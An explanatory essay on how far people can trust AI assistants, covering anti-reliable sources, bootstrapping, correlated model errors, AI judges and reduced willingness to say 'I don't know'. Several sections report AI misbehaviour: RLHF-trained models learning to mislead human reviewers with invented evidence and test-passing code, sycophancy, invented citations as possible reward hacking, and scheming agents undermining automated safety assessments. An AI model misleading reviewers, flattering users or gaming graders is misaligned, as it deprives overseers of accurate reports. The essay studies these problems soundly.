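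Judging a source by whether its reports match existing beliefs fails if the source is *anti-reliable*, meaning wrong more often than right. An agent that starts out mildly trusting takes each false report as evidence and grows surer of the wrong answer. Later reports then match what the agent believes, so it trusts the source more. Olsson's formula allows for anti-reliable sources, but the simulated agents still didn't detect them.

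Longer records wouldn't have solved this. Suppose a source, asked the same question thousands of times, answers "yes" 90% of the time. Either the true answer is "yes" and the source is right 90% of the time, or it is "no" and the source is right 10% of the time. More reports would make the 90% estimate more precise but wouldn't show which explanation is correct, so the agent's conclusion depends on its initial trust in the source. Starting with no trust either way doesn't help, because then the agent learns nothing from the reports. And if the source answers at random, even an agent that knows this can learn nothing from it.

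An AI assistant can be anti-reliable on some questions, meaning wrong more often than right, without lying. If it treats every study that mentions school start times and marks as support for a link between them, it will be wrong about most of the claims that researchers have tested and failed to confirm.

Agents did better when they knew at the start how often hypotheses of this kind were true. *Expectation-Based Bayesian Belief Revision* (Merdes, 2018) reports that the strategy fails systematically in unfavourable conditions but can beat a fixed guess when background knowledge is accurate enough. This makes sense because an agent that is justifiably 95% sure of an answer almost knows the outcome already. Even so, errors stayed large across much of the range tested.

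### A simpler model, and two problems with updating in steps

The philosophers Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann proposed a simpler model, in which a source is either perfectly reliable or answers at random. If the analyst thought the two equally likely, the disagreement above would lower her confidence in the claim from 0.80 to 0.57 and her confidence that the source is reliable from 0.50 to 0.29.

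The two models differ most when a source contradicts itself. Suppose she asks the assistant the same question three times and gets "yes", "no" and "yes". In Olsson's model, many levels of reliability could explain this. In Bovens and Hartmann's, a perfect source never contradicts itself, so her trust drops to zero and her confidence in the claim returns to where it started. That happens only if she considers all three answers together. When agents revise their beliefs after each report and then disregard the report, the two models are almost equally accurate, and neither is much more accurate than keeping trust fixed.

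Revising in steps is also flawed, because the result depends on the order of the answers. Suppose the analyst who started at 0.80 gets a "no" from the assistant and then, when she asks again, a "yes". If she updates after each answer with Olsson's formula, she ends at 0.75, or at 0.77 if the answers come in the opposite order. Considered together, the two answers cancel out and should leave her at 0.80. To avoid the problem, she would have to remember every answer and recalculate from the beginning each time, using the trust she had before the first one, so her updated trust would never affect how she weighed an answer.

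Expectation-based updating can also polarise groups. Hahn and colleagues simulated groups of 30, 60 and 90 agents that received evidence from the world and from each other, along with copies that received the same evidence from the world but didn't communicate. They called a group polarised if it contained both an agent more than 99.9% sure that the hypothesis was true and one more than 99.9% sure that it was false. Without communication, agents with fixed trust never polarised, but agents that revised their trust sometimes did, and communication made their polarisation worse, especially in larger groups. Accuracy was the agents' only motive. The table above shows how polarisation can start. After the same "no", a colleague who was 20% confident in the claim trusts the assistant more, while the analyst trusts it less.

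### When people can see the errors

*Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) studied people who could plainly see whether an AI tool had succeeded. The study showed 577 US adults ten attempts by a tool to draw a diagram from a written prompt. One, three or five of the attempts failed, either on the simplest diagrams or on the most complex. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, which would earn them 50 cents for each success. The computer drew a random price, and they paid it only if they had bid at least that much, so their best strategy was to bid what they thought the chance was worth.

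People who had seen one error bid 27 cents on average, those who had seen three bid 24, and those who had seen five bid 21. Bids fell as errors increased, as they should have, but not by much. Someone who expected the tool to succeed as often as it had in the demonstration, and cared only about average winnings, would have bid about 45, 35 and 25 cents. A weaker response made sense because participants had seen only ten examples and had to write their own prompts.

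The researchers had expected errors on easy diagrams to discourage people more than errors on hard ones, because a tool that fails at something simple seems less predictable. Average bids were 23 cents after easy errors and 25 cents after hard ones, not a significant difference. In a questionnaire, however, easy errors lowered people's expectations of AI more than hard ones did. In an exploratory analysis, people who rarely or never read or watch anything about AI bid less after five easy errors than after five hard ones. Perhaps people who follow the subject already expect AI to fail unpredictably.

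This matters for the analyst because the errors she can see will mostly be simple ones, such as a wrong date or a citation to a paper about something else. If a human researcher made them, she would worry about the rest of the work, but it is less clear how much she should worry when an AI does. In the experiment, the tool that failed on simple diagrams drew the complex ones correctly, so participants who simply counted errors were not being foolish. Even if the assistant makes no silly mistakes, it may still have weighed the studies badly.

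### Cognitive islands

In some fields, outsiders can't see even large errors. Nguyen calls a field a *cognitive island* if only experts in it can recognise other experts. Such a field is subtle, as number theory is, but also isolated, meaning that no field with visible results depends on it. His most likely examples are morality and aesthetics.

Isolation matters because people can judge a subtle field indirectly, through another field that relies on it. Most people can't judge particle physics, but nuclear engineers rely on it, and anyone can see that reactors and bombs work. The philosopher Philip Kitcher calls this *indirect calibration*. Nguyen also calls fields that are nearly islands "cognitive swamps". His example is high-end finance before the mortgage crash, where tests existed but outsiders found them hard to apply.

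Michael Cholbi argued that moral experts are useless as advisers, because only people who don't need their advice can recognise them. The same argument would apply to any cognitive island. Nguyen replies that it assumes expertise is all or nothing. Someone may reason well but slowly, and defer to a quicker friend when a decision is urgent. Someone with generally sound judgement may have a blind spot about race, and rely on a friend whose judgement has proved good on everything else. People also ask for advice to confirm a view they already hold, as when someone hurt by a spouse's remark asks a friend whether she is overreacting.

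A harder problem is how someone on an island could recognise an adviser whose judgement is better than her own. If she judges advisers by whether they agree with her, every disagreement counts against them. Nguyen answers that she can also consider how they came to agree. An academic adviser may keep producing arguments that she resists at first and then accepts. A friend may explain her intuitions better than she can, or point out details in a painting that she then sees for herself.

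These seem like good reasons to trust a person but are weaker reasons to trust an AI assistant. An assistant can offer new arguments on almost any question within seconds, and it can put a user's hunch into clear words whether or not the hunch is right. The user may then feel that she has found a superior adviser when the assistant has only stated her own opinion more clearly.

Even with human advisers, Nguyen thinks, these methods help only people whose judgement is roughly sound to begin with. Others risk what he calls a *runaway personal echo chamber*, which threatens anyone who meets three conditions:

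1. She relies on other experts to check and reinforce her own abilities and beliefs.
2. She uses those same abilities and beliefs to judge how expert they are.
3. No check that is independent of her own abilities would reveal a failure, either hers or theirs.

When an assistant takes the expert's place, only some uses meet these conditions. Someone who only wants a letter typed up, for example, is not using the assistant to check her judgement. For people who do use an assistant to check their judgement, and who evaluate it with that same judgement, the question is what could expose a mistake.

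| Use | What could expose a mistake | Are all three conditions met? |
|---|---|---|
| Fixing a program that crashes | The program still crashes | No |
| Forecasting next year's school enrolment | Next year's count | No, provided that she compares them |
| Summarising research on start times | A specialist who reads the studies | In practice, if she never consults one |
| Deciding whether a school policy is fair | More moral judgement | Yes, if morality is an island |
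| Judging whether a poem is any good | More aesthetic judgement | Yes, if aesthetics is an island |

Independent checks on the analyst's question exist, but they take time and expertise. If her district moved its school start times and marks went up, that would be weak evidence about the assistant's reliability, because marks rise for many reasons and a summary can misreport the literature and still point to the right policy.

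She should also be careful with indirect calibration, where success at an obvious task is used to judge reliability on a subtle one. The success of nuclear engineering is evidence for particle physics because reactors depend on the physics being right. Excellent code that the assistant writes for her office isn't the same kind of evidence for its summary of the education research, because the software would run just as well if the summary were wrong.

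Nguyen considers whether people could escape the trap by listening to everyone instead of choosing whom to trust. In simulations by Bert Baumgaertner, this worked only if the more confident agents also tended to be right. Otherwise, listening to everyone favoured the beliefs people already held most firmly. Nguyen concludes that runaway echo chambers on true islands are inescapable, at least until someone finds a better solution.

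### Asking the source about itself

A user with no outside check might ask the assistant whether its answer is sound. The 18th-century philosopher Thomas Reid thought this kind of test was ridiculous, like finding out whether a man is honest by asking him. William Alston coined the term *epistemic circularity* for using a source, directly or indirectly, to establish its own reliability.

The indirect version can be hard to notice. Jonathan Vogel's example is Roxanne, who has no idea whether her car's fuel gauge is accurate. When it reads "full", she believes the tank is full and notes that the gauge was right. After doing this many times, she has a perfect record for the gauge and concludes that it is reliable, without ever looking in the tank. This is *bootstrapping*, and Anton could do the same with his doses.

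A user of an AI assistant can do the same thing in small steps. Suppose the analyst has no opinion on a question and, as before, gives even odds that the assistant is right 90% or 50% of the time. It answers "yes", so she becomes 70% confident, and her trust that it is the 90% assistant correctly stays at 0.50. A week later she has come to think of the 70% as her own view. She asks again and gets the same answer, which fits her belief, so her trust rises to 0.57. After five identical answers, Olsson's formula puts her at 99.5% confidence in the claim and 0.86 trust in the better assistant. If the assistant was bound to repeat itself, the last four answers gave her no new information, and she should still be at 70% and 0.50.

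Philosophers disagree about where such reasoning goes wrong. Vogel blamed *reliabilism*, the view that a belief is justified if it comes from a reliable process. If the gauge is reliable, then every step Roxanne takes is reliable too, so reliabilism implies that her conclusion is justified. Stewart Cohen argued that the problem affects any theory that lets people gain knowledge from a source before they know it is reliable, because such a theory makes it too easy to learn that the source is reliable.

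The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Circularity* explains that the obvious remedy, requiring independent knowledge that a source is reliable before believing it, leads to scepticism. To check one source, a person must use another, which she must first check with a third, and she will eventually run out of sources. So knowledge seems too easy without this requirement and impossible with it. Some philosophers, including Crispin Wright, reply that people are entitled to trust their basic faculties without evidence. Critics answer that this shows only that trusting them is practical.

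This dilemma is serious for perception and memory, because nobody can check them without using them. It is much less serious for an AI assistant, because the analyst can refuse to believe the assistant until she has independent evidence of its reliability and still have her eyes, her memory, the library and her colleagues. She can't prove from scratch that all of these are reliable, but she relied on them before she had the assistant.

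Barnett (2013), in *What's the Matter with Epistemic Circularity?*, argues that Roxanne's first mistake is to believe the readings of a gauge she knows nothing about. Suppose the gauge has five possible readings. If it gave them at random, it would be right ten days in a row only about once in 10 million tries. So if she were justified in believing each reading, she would also be justified in concluding that the gauge is reliable. Barnett finds it very hard to deny any of the steps from the first claim to the second, and so rejects the first.

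On this view, asking a questionable source about itself is, with some qualifications, no worse than asking it about anything else. In Barnett's example, Raymond visits an island where knights always answer correctly, knaves always answer incorrectly, and fools answer at random. He asks a stranger, "Are you a knight?" and the stranger says yes. If Raymond began by thinking the three types equally likely, the chance that the stranger is a knight rises from 33% to 40%. But the chance that the stranger is a knave rises just as much, because a knave would also say yes. Raymond should still expect the stranger to be right half the time on average, so the answer gives him no more reason than before to believe the stranger about the weather.

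Barnett's general rule is that a person's confidence in a source's answer should equal the reliability she expects of the source, provided she has no reason to find a "yes" from it more believable than a "no". For the analyst, that means 70%. If she is 85% confident in each answer, she must expect about 85% of a long series to be right. That makes sense only if she is now 87.5% sure she has the better assistant, even though she started at 50% and has checked nothing.

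How much she learns by asking "Is your answer sound?" therefore depends on how often the assistant says yes when it is wrong. Suppose she thinks an answer is 70% likely to be right. If the assistant says yes after 95% of its right answers and 95% of its wrong ones, a yes should leave her estimate at 70%. If it says yes after only 60% of its wrong answers, a yes should raise her estimate to 79%, and a no should lower it to 23%. So the question can be worth asking even though it isn't an independent check. But she needs to get those percentages from someone who has compared the assistant's replies with the right answers. Asking would be a waste of time with a system like the small on-device model in *Confidently Wrong, Silently So*, whose stated confidence was uninformative.

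She could also cross-examine the assistant by asking for each study's sample size, result and main weakness, and looking for contradictions. *Is Epistemic Circularity Bad?* defends this as a benign kind of bootstrapping, in which one critically uses a large body of a witness's testimony to judge how reliable the witness is. Cross-examination could expose an assistant that makes things up as it goes along, but probably not one that misreads every study in the same way.

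## Why a second model or reviewer may add little

An analyst who doubts one assistant's answer about school start times can ask two others the same question. Suppose each of the three models is right on 80% of yes-or-no questions like hers. If their errors are independent, all three are right on 51.2% of questions and all wrong on 0.8%, so a unanimous answer is right 98.5% of the time.

Now suppose all three models fail together on one question in ten and err independently on the rest, with each model still 80% accurate overall. All three are then right on 63% of questions and wrong on 10%, so a unanimous answer is right only 86% of the time. The analyst would also see unanimous answers more often, on 73% of questions instead of 52%, which could make the models look more dependable.

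Errors that two sources tend to make on the same questions are *correlated errors*. Their correlation is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if the two sources always fail on the same questions. In the second case above it is 0.44. A formula that the statistician Leslie Kish devised for surveys converts this into a number of independent opinions. If *n* models have an average error correlation of *ρ*, together they are worth about

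n ÷ [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

independent models. Three models with a correlation of 0.44 are worth about 1.6.

### How often models err together

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg et al., 2025) compared models' answers to multiple-choice questions on two public leaderboards, one covering 349 models and the other 71. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 42% of the time on the first leaderboard and 60% on the second. Random choices among the wrong options would have matched 13% and 33% of the time. Models from the same company shared wrong answers more often, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. One model from Google and one from Writer, which have no publicly stated connection, gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong.

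Some of this overlap may come from the questions, since a tempting wrong option can mislead people too. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tried to separate the effect of the questions from that of the models. Nine models from seven families read 1,000 pairs of sentences and judged whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The answer chosen by most of 100 human annotators counted as correct, and disagreement among the annotators was used to measure difficulty. The nine models were equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. When they all agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, compared with 99.99% if their errors had been independent. Difficulty explained only 7% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and what independent voting would have achieved, or about 14% with a finer measure. Some of the "errors" may be defensible minority readings,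 because the correct answer was defined by majority opinion.

Newer and more accurate models share even more of their errors. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) asked models which of two responses was better. GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91–93% of the time, but their error correlation was 0.56, and they made the same error together 7.7 times as often as independent models would have. The three models' judgments provided about as much evidence as 1.4 independent judges would have.

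Strong models correlated much less with small, freely downloadable ones, at only 0.07. Adding five small models to a panel of six strong ones made it equivalent to 3.8 independent judges, up from 1.9. But a majority vote of this mixed panel was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for GPT, Claude and Grok alone. On a second set of questions, about safety, the strong models lost most of their advantage and the mixed panel did best. Adding a weaker model's independent opinion helps only if that model is accurate enough.

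Several experiments compared a majority vote with the best single model. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) asked 15 models legal questions and found that models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. *SLMJury* (2026) tried every panel of three from its five best small judges.

| Test | Majority vote | Best single model |
|---|---|---|
| *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, 15 models | 84.3% | 90.5% |
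| Kohli, 9 models, main set of sentence pairs | 72.0% | 71.8% |
| Kohli, 9 models, second set of sentence pairs | 77.7% | 84.2% |
| *SLMJury*, best panel of 3 | 89.61% | 89.55% |

The comparison is a little unfair to voting, because the researchers needed the right answers to know which model was best, and the analyst doesn't have them. On Kohli's main set, the average model was right about 67.5% of the time, so taking the vote would have been better than choosing a model at random.

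On the Colombian questions, at least one of the 15 models was right 98.4% of the time. This helps only someone who can tell which one, and the vote couldn't. (Some of the lone right answers may also have been lucky guesses.)

Panels of models with the same average correlation between pairs can also fail differently as a group. Suppose three models each miss 20 questions out of 100, and each pair misses 10 in common. If those 10 are the same for every pair, all three models miss them. A majority vote is then right 90% of the time, and when all three agree, they are right 86% of the time. If each pair instead misses a separate set of 10, no question is missed by all three. A unanimous answer is then always right, but a majority vote is right only 70% of the time.

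Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, proves that correlations between pairs of models' errors are not enough to determine how often all the models fail together. That rate limits the accuracy of any method that picks one of the models' answers, because no such method can be right when every answer is wrong. Among 67 models from 21 providers, all were wrong on 5.2% of a set of mathematics problems, about twice the rate expected from the pairwise correlations. That 5.2% was only 17 problems, so the true rate could be anywhere from 3% to 8%. On graduate-level science questions without answer options, the rate was 12.7%.

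### AI judges

The analyst could show a second model the first model's answer and ask whether it is right, instead of asking the second model the same question. Researchers and developers do this on a large scale, using language models as "judges" to grade other models' work.

In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) had nine AI judges without an answer key mark 39 models' answers to 8,707 hard questions. The judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers adjusted for the models' accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from a much smaller model in its own family as right, and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. On the multiple-choice version of the questions, the small model had scored 41% and Llama 51%.

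A judge without an answer key has the same problem as the analyst when she scores the assistant by whether it agrees with her. It passes wrong answers that it would have given itself and fails right ones that it wouldn't. Kim and colleagues found both effects when they used one model's answers as the key for the others: judges overrated models less accurate than themselves and underrated more accurate ones. Goel and colleagues also compared 130 models and found that the more capable ones made more similar mistakes. Their evidence is correlational and comes from multiple-choice tests, which are quite different from an essay about school hours.

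In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) tested whether a model is worst at judging answers it cannot improve on its own. They planted errors in good answers to 500 difficult requests, mostly in mathematics and programming, for instance by swapping cause and effect or deleting an essential detail. Models then tried to improve the damaged answers, with or without feedback that explained the error.

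The researchers chose cases in which a small model had repaired an error with feedback but not without it, and asked a larger model which of the two revisions was better. The larger model picked the right revision 87.7% of the time when it could repair the error unaided, but only 72.2% of the time when it had needed feedback itself.

Judges did worse when the revisions came from the larger model. Even a judge stronger than that model chose the repaired version in only 54.6% of cases, and otherwise called a tie or preferred the version that was still wrong. In real conversations it chose the repaired version 34% of the time, but this figure is less certain because the automatic test of whether a revision had solved the user's problem agreed poorly with human annotators.

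When planted errors were the only difference between an original answer and its damaged copy, judges chose the original at least 96% of the time. They did worse when both versions had been rewritten, and the researchers found that they then gave too much weight to style. This is a problem for the analyst, because a second assistant is most likely to approve a flawed summary when it could not have written a sound one.

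Larger panels of judges don't solve the problem either. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) found that asking the same small model up to five times instead of once raised its accuracy only from 46.3% to 48.2%, and that mixing model families under a shared prompt did not make their errors independent. One of the stronger judges changed 14.7% of its verdicts when the two answers it was comparing swapped places.

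### Training on human approval

A human reviewer may also add little, because developers train most assistants partly on human approval, which can make the remaining errors harder for people to see. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), people rate or compare answers, another model learns to predict their judgments, and training adjusts the assistant to produce answers that this model rates highly. This discourages errors that the raters notice but not those they miss, and it rewards errors they find convincing.

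Suppose an assistant makes 10 obvious errors and 10 subtle ones in every 100 answers, and reviewers catch 90% of the obvious errors and 20% of the subtle ones. They catch 11 of the 20, or 55%. Now suppose training removes the same share of each kind of error as reviewers catch, leaving one obvious error and eight subtle ones. Reviewers catch an average of 2.5 of these nine, or 28%. The assistant's accuracy has risen from 80% to 91%, and fewer errors get past review. But a manager who still thinks review catches 55% of errors will see 2.5 corrections and conclude that about two errors got past, when 6.5 did.

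In an early experiment, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, found that training increased approval of the models' answers without making them more accurate. They trained a model with 7 billion parameters, small even then, to answer questions about long passages and argue for its answers, and another to write programs. Thirty-five people hired online had three minutes to judge each reading answer, and ten students had ten minutes to judge each program. All were paid more for correct judgements.

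After training, approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, but correctness barely changed. In one version of the reading task, people accepted 41.0% of wrong answers before training and 65.1% afterwards. Their overall error rate rose from 42.9% to 58.5%, which is worse than guessing, since each question had two options. The trained model had learned to select or invent supporting evidence. The model trained to write code produced programs that were harder to read and that passed the simple tests people tried, though this is less surprising because training rewarded it for passing the two simplest tests.

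Both models are now very old, and the reviewers might have caught more errors with more time. Later work has found related effects of the same kind of training. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) reports that sycophancy, the tendency to affirm a user's view even when it is wrong, often increases after such training. If the analyst mentions the conclusion her office expects, the assistant may agree partly because she mentioned it.

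Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, put 900 questions about law, science and medicine to models at several stages of training. The rate of invented citations rose from 4.8% before the later stages of training to 56.7% after them. Asking for sources made the models invent far more citations after those stages, but didn't have this effect on most of the models before them. A simple scorer that rated surface features of citations, without checking whether they existed, rated the later models' output higher 86% of the time, mainly because it contained more citations.

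Naboulsi's answer to the title question is "possibly, but not proven." Trained models may invent sources because raters rewarded answers that looked well supported, or because the models learned to follow instructions and were told to cite something. The prediction that invention would rise most where the incentive was strongest also failed. Whichever explanation is right, an analyst who accepts a summary because it has a dozen citations applies much the same standard as the simple scorer.

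### The case of automated alignment research

In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute (2026) examine what could happen when shared errors and flawed review occur together. They consider a plan for *alignment* research, which tries to ensure that AI systems act as people intend. Under this plan, AI agents would do more and more of the research needed to decide whether the next, more capable agent is safe. This research would produce an overall safety assessment, an estimate of the probability that the new agent is not "scheming" (covertly pursuing a hidden objective).

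Bowkis and colleagues also assume that the agents doing the research are not scheming. They argue that the assessment could still be convincing and badly wrong, because much of the work consists of "tasks without clear evaluation criteria, for which human judgement is systematically flawed". Some tasks without clear criteria are still easy to supervise. For example, people can easily recognise a bus in a picture, even though they would struggle to define what one looks like. It is much harder to judge how far results from a small model apply to a larger one, and reviewers may all make the same mistake.

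People make such mistakes in their own research too. Bowkis and colleagues give five reasons why errors in AI research may be harder to spot:

1. Training on human approval leaves behind the errors that reviewers tend to miss.
2. Agents make mistakes that people wouldn't make and so don't look for. An agent might name a test file "scheming_test.py", for example, and give the test away to the model taking it.
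3. Agents share weights, training data and training methods, so their errors are more correlated than those of human researchers.
4. Agents produce so much research that the connections between studies become hard to trace.
5. Some arguments may eventually depend on concepts that people cannot follow at all.

The evidence for these reasons is uneven. Wen and colleagues' experiment supports the first, and measurements of correlated errors support the third. For example, Kohli's panel of models was equivalent to 2.2 independent judges, compared with 5.8 for human annotators. The fifth reason is a prediction about systems that don't exist yet.

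Combining individually sound results can also introduce errors. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers, each giving evidence that a new agent is not scheming. All ten assume that the "persona selection model", a theory of how AI agents behave, is correct. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that scheming and not scheming start out equally likely, and that if the theory is right, each paper's result is twice as likely from a safe agent as from a scheming one. Ten independent results of this kind favour safety by 1,024 to 1, which puts the chance of scheming at about 0.1%.

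But suppose there is a 10% chance that the theory is wrong, and that if it is wrong, a scheming agent would produce the same reassuring results as a safe one. The evidence from the ten papers now favours safety by only about 10 to 1, and the chance of scheming is about 9%. Another hundred papers with the same assumption would hardly change these figures. Every paper could be correct given that assumption, and a reviewer who checked them one at a time would find nothing wrong.

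A common proposal for supervising difficult work is to split it into parts that people can judge. Bowkis and colleagues think this may help, but see two problems. Some parts will still need difficult judgements, such as how relevant an experiment is, and someone has to put the parts back together. In the example, even if ten reviewers each gave the right answer about one paper, the overall assessment would be wrong if someone multiplied their answers as though they were independent. Existing methods mostly assume that recombining the parts is straightforward, as it is when each part is a step in a deductive argument.

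Adding "How are these ten results related?" as another part doesn't solve this, because the answer is also hard to check. Papers can depend on one another as a group even when no two of them seem related. An agent could simplify the calculation by picking out a few key papers, but the reviewers would then have to trust its choice. The analyst faces a smaller version of the problem if her dozen studies all measure marks the same way and she doesn't know whether that measure is sound.

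### When different judgements help

Science has often done well despite poor individual judgement. Most 19th-century physicists believed that light travelled through an invisible medium, the aether, until Michelson and Morley's experiment of 1887 and Einstein's theory of 1905 led them to abandon it. Bowkis and colleagues accept that repeated testing corrects many such mistakes, though less well in fields such as psychology, where hypotheses are harder to verify. They worry that a mistaken safety assessment could lead to the release of a dangerous system before anyone finds the mistake. A briefing on school hours can be corrected later, so the analyst has more reason to rely on repeated testing, as long as someone keeps testing the claim.

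People and AI systems can also correct each other if they make different mistakes. Someone who works out the answer for herself before reading the AI's doesn't need to recognise the AI's mistake, because the two answers will differ. Bowkis and colleagues' point that unfamiliar mistakes are hard to spot applies to a different kind of checking, in which someone reads the AI's argument looking for the usual human slips and may miss an unusual one.

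In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) had people and an AI fact-checker judge the accuracy of 1,918 sentences from answers that Google's Gemini had given to users. The AI, which had a search engine, was right 87.7% of the time. Individual people hired online were right 75.1% of the time, and a majority vote among them was right 80.6% of the time. The researchers ran the fact-checker 50 times on each sentence and used the share of runs that agreed as its confidence. On the 280 sentences where its confidence was 62% or lower, people were right 71.3% of the time and the AI was right 60.5% of the time. Using human votes for those sentences and the AI for the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

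They then gave people different kinds of AI help with the difficult sentences. Showing them only the AI's search results and the quotations it selected raised individual accuracy from 69.3% to 73.3%. This helped when the AI was right and did no harm when it was wrong. When people also saw the AI's reasoning and verdicts, they did better where it was right but worse where it was wrong, and their overall accuracy did not improve significantly. With votes from people who had seen only the evidence, the combined system reached 91.3% accuracy. Some of this gain may have come from practice, since people from earlier rounds could take part again.

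Practice mattered in a third round, when individuals working without help were right 82.7% of the time. Showing people the evidence no longer made a significant difference, and showing them the AI's reasoning, verdicts and confidence made them less accurate.

In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) tested a wider range of tasks, including spotting deception and unsafe plans, and deliberately chose ones that were difficult for both people and AI. They collected 35,613 judgements from 416 people on 3,957 items. Groups of three people, deciding by vote, were right 62.5% of the time, and Claude Sonnet was right 65.3% of the time. The groups were right and Sonnet wrong on 12.7% of items, so someone who always knew which to believe would have been right 78.0% of the time.

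Part of that 12.7% could be luck, since random guessing would be right on about half of the yes-or-no questions that an AI gets wrong. The correlations between errors are better evidence that people add something. People's errors had a correlation of 0.41 with the models' errors, while Sonnet's and Gemini's errors had a correlation of 0.60 with each other, so a person was a more independent check than a second model.

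Shi and colleagues had much less success using this independence. They tested 260 combinations of tasks, confidence measures and ways of pairing people with models. Even with the best rule for each combination, choosing between the human and AI answers was on average 0.3 percentage points less accurate than relying on the human or the AI alone, whichever was more accurate. Jain and colleagues had a confidence score that showed fairly well where their fact-checker was likely to fail, but the scores in Shi and colleagues' study were not good enough to do this.

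Help from the AI also made people's errors more like the AI's. In one condition, people saw up to three possible answers from Sonnet, in random order, with a short argument for each. Their overall accuracy hardly changed, from 62.5% to 61.7%. But their accuracy fell from 36.7% to 20.6% on items Sonnet got wrong alone, and rose by 7.3 points on items it got right. Under the earlier model of agreement, this is roughly what would happen if people copied Sonnet on 44% of items and otherwise judged as before, though copying at that rate would have raised accuracy on the items Sonnet got right by about 10 points instead of 7.3.

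The researchers did not treat the conditions as a controlled experiment, so the comparison doesn't prove that the help caused the change. But offering alternatives did not keep people's judgement independent. On one deception task, when Sonnet's first choice was wrong and another answer on the list was right, people who chose from the list picked the right answer only 11% of the time.

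## How AI answers change confidence and the willingness to say "I don't know"

If the analyst can't tell whether the studies on school start times support the claim, she can write in her briefing that she doesn't know. *Suspending judgement* means declining to answer because one does not know enough. It keeps her from passing on a mistake she couldn't catch, but only if she realises how little she knows. Recent experiments suggest that people suspend judgement much less often when they can get an answer from an AI tool.

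### Questions about films

Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, ran five experiments in which 3,132 people answered six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. Participants could always write "I don't know" or leave the answer blank. The researchers chose details that people rarely write about online, so that a language model would probably invent an answer. The model they used, Step 3.5 Flash, was wrong almost every time. (One of its recorded answers, that the turtle in the animated film *Momo* is green, counts as acceptable under their scoring.)

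In Study 1a, participants who could ask the model each question suspended judgement on 6% of questions, compared with 36% for people without AI. The model failed to respond to about a tenth of requests, so in Study 1b the researchers showed people answers it had given earlier. The rates were then 3% with AI and 44% without.

The other three experiments added payments for half the participants, who earned 10 cents for each right answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one and got nothing for declining to answer. In Study 4, the AI's answer appeared beside every question whether or not people wanted it, much as search engines now show AI summaries.

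| Study | Money at stake | Declined, without AI | Declined, with AI | Right, without AI | Right, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | No | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| 2 | Yes | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| 3 | No | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| 3 | Yes | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| 4 | No | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| 4 | Yes | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

People with AI answered more questions but got fewer right. So the AI's answers must have replaced some answers that people would have got right on their own, as well as some cases of "I don't know". This is surprising, because people usually give advice too little weight, moving only about a third of the way towards an adviser's opinion.

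Money made people somewhat more careful. They asked for the AI's answer less often, 4.9 times out of six, down from 5.4 in Study 2, and they got more questions right when AI was available. But they still answered far too often. At the average rates in Study 3, people with AI lost about 6 cents per question, compared with about half a cent for people without it.

Before collecting the data, the researchers predicted that money would make people decline more often and that access to AI would weaken this effect. None of the three experiments supported this prediction. In Study 3, money raised the rate of declining by 9 percentage points without AI and by 6 points with it, but the difference between these increases was not significant. Among people with AI, the rate more than quadrupled, though only from 2% to 8%. In Study 2, where the instructions mentioned the money only once, it had no significant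 effect on the rate of declining in either group.

### Confidence and the threshold for answering

Participants in Study 2 also rated their confidence in each answer from 0 to 100. With no money at stake, average confidence was 29.6 without AI and 75.9 with it. People without AI were right 28% of the time, so their average confidence was close to their accuracy, although averages can match even when individual ratings are poorly calibrated. People with AI were right 10% of the time, so they were overconfident by about 66 points. When money was at stake, average confidence was 37.7 without AI and 73.5 with it.

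Marcoccia and colleagues suggest that a fluent answer lowers the threshold at which people decide they know enough to respond. The confidence ratings also fit a simpler explanation, that the threshold stays the same and the AI's answer raises people's confidence above it.

Suppose a right answer gains *g*, a wrong one costs *l*, and declining gains and costs nothing. Answering pays, on average, if the probability of being right is greater than

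l ÷ (g + l)

In the experiments the gain and the loss were equal, so the confidence threshold for answering was 50%. People with AI had an average confidence of 73.5, and if that confidence had been justified, it would have been sensible to answer nearly every question. Their mistake may have been overconfidence rather than setting the threshold too low. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to compare how often people with and without AI decline to answer when they are equally confident.

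The analyst would need a different remedy in each case. Suppose her office thinks a wrong claim in a briefing does three times as much harm as a right one does good. By the formula, she should report a conclusion only if she is more than 75% confident in it. If the assistant had lowered her threshold, writing this rule down might restore the threshold. But if the assistant had raised her confidence, the rule would do little, because someone as confident as the average participant who used AI would already be above 75%.

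### What the film experiments cannot show

Participants didn't know that the AI was nearly always wrong, and nobody told them whether their answers were right. Those who had used assistants like GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash might also reasonably have expected good answers about films. When the researchers put the same questions to these three models, all of them failed on the hardest one, about a character's car, but were often right on the others.

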